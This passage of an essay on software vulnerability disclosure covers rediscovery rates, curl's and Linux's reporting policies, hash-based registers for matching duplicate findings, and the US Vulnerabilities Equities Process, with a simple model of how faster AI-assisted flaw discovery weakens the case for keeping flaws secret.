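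Public handling draws attention to a flaw, so it has to produce a fix fast enough to make up for that. Suppose private handling takes 30 days, while public handling takes five but attackers exploit one in ten of the published flaws before the fix. At a rediscovery rate of 1.08 a year, others would find 8% of the privately handled flaws within the 30 days, and at 2.5 a year they would find 19%. If all rediscoveries were by attackers, public handling would be safer only at the higher rate. If attackers made only a tenth of them, they would find 1% or 2% of the flaws, and private handling would be safer at both rates.

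The best argument for the Linux rule is therefore that it reduces the maintainers' workload. They can use the time they save on duplicate reports to fix any flaw, including those reported privately.

As a compromise, the developers of curl now want low- and medium-severity flaws reported in the public bug tracker and more serious ones reported privately, according to *Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026). Bressers recommends similar policies to other open-source projects because they are overwhelmed by reports. Making only the less serious reports public limits the damage if nobody else would have found the flaw. But a finder may underrate a flaw, or an attacker may combine several minor ones into a serious attack.

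Fixing a flaw without announcing it has become less useful now that models can work out the flaw from the changed code. It is a particularly poor choice when others often find the same flaws, because users who don't know an update matters for security may put off installing it while attackers are already using the flaw.

A shared register would let finders learn that they have found the same flaw without revealing their findings to each other. Each finder would post a hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw, and matching hashes would mean that two finders had found the same one. The fingerprints in Anthropic's ledger are hashes of this kind.

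Two people rarely describe a flaw in exactly the same words, and even the smallest difference produces a completely different hash. Finders could agree on a standard description, such as the function's name and the type of mistake, but then an attacker could guess it. A program with 50,000 functions and 20 types of mistake allows only a million descriptions, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in seconds. Adding a secret random number to each description prevents guessing, but then two finders' hashes of the same flaw no longer match.

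A trusted coordinator such as CERT/CC could compare the descriptions privately instead. Participants could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties learn which items their lists share and nothing else. A dishonest participant could still submit guesses and see which ones match, so the organizers would have to limit entries. Attackers who wanted to keep a flaw secret would not take part, so even if the register showed no match, someone else might already have found the flaw.

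### Keeping a flaw secret on purpose

Officials from several US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether the government should report a flaw it has found or keep it for spying. They weigh the flaw's value to intelligence and law enforcement against the harm to Americans if somebody else finds it. The charter that the White House published in November 2017 lists how likely others are to find the flaw among the considerations, and calls for a yearly review of any decision to keep one.

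The two main studies of human rediscovery came out earlier that year, and people used them to argue for opposite policies. RAND's low figure supported keeping flaws secret. If rivals rarely find the same flaws, disclosure gives the public little protection and takes a tool away from the agency. Herr and colleagues found higher rates and concluded the opposite. In CyberScoop's *Study*, Herr said that agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each decision more critically.

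Herr and colleagues also estimated how much harm retention might do. They combined an outside estimate of the number of flaws the National Security Agency held with a count of 54 zero-days that attackers used in 2015. They calculated that rediscovery of the agency's flaws could account for between 4 and 18 of the 54 (7.5% to 33%). They used rediscovery rates from the July version of their paper and later lowered those rates. The estimate also holds only if attackers made the rediscoveries, since researchers normally report the flaws they find.

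Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity, told CyberScoop that the data didn't support such a broad conclusion. Many of the flaws seemed to have been found by fuzzing, a fairly basic technique, and bounty hunters may report different flaws from those a rival agency would find. Aitel added that measuring the real overlap would require security clearances from the United States, China and Russia. Herr replied that even ten more zero-days a year would be a serious problem.

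Neither study settles the policy question, but they agree that the case for keeping a flaw weakens as rediscovery becomes faster, and a simple model shows by how much. Let λ_d be the yearly rate at which others find the flaw and get it fixed, and λ_h the rate at which a hostile party finds it. If the agency keeps the flaw until one of these happens, then

expected years of use = 1 / (λ_d + λ_h)

chance that the hostile party finds it first = λ_h / (λ_d + λ_h)

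With λ_d = 0.13 and λ_h = 0.015, which add up to RAND's average rate, the agency can expect 6.9 years of use and runs a 10% risk of harm. If AI makes everyone's searches ten times as productive, the expected use falls to a tenth of that, about eight months, but the risk is still 10%.

Suppose a hostile party's use of the flaw would do damage equal to the value of 20 years of spying with it. The expected damage then equals the value of about two years of spying. Keeping the flaw is worthwhile at the old rates, when the agency expects 6.9 years of use, but not at the new rates.

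Defenders who search faster might also reduce the damage by cutting short a hostile party's use of the flaw. This would help most against slow, careful spying and less against an attacker who can break into thousands of machines in a day, so the case for disclosure grows most for flaws that allow sudden, widespread attacks.

A yearly review is also too slow at the higher rates. At RAND's average rate, others would find about 13% of retained flaws between reviews, and at ten times that rate they would find 77%. Officials could instead use public models to search for each retained flaw, disclose any that the models find, and repeat the search whenever a developer releases a better model. An agency with capable models of its own would also lose less by disclosing a flaw, because it could replace it more easily than in 2017.
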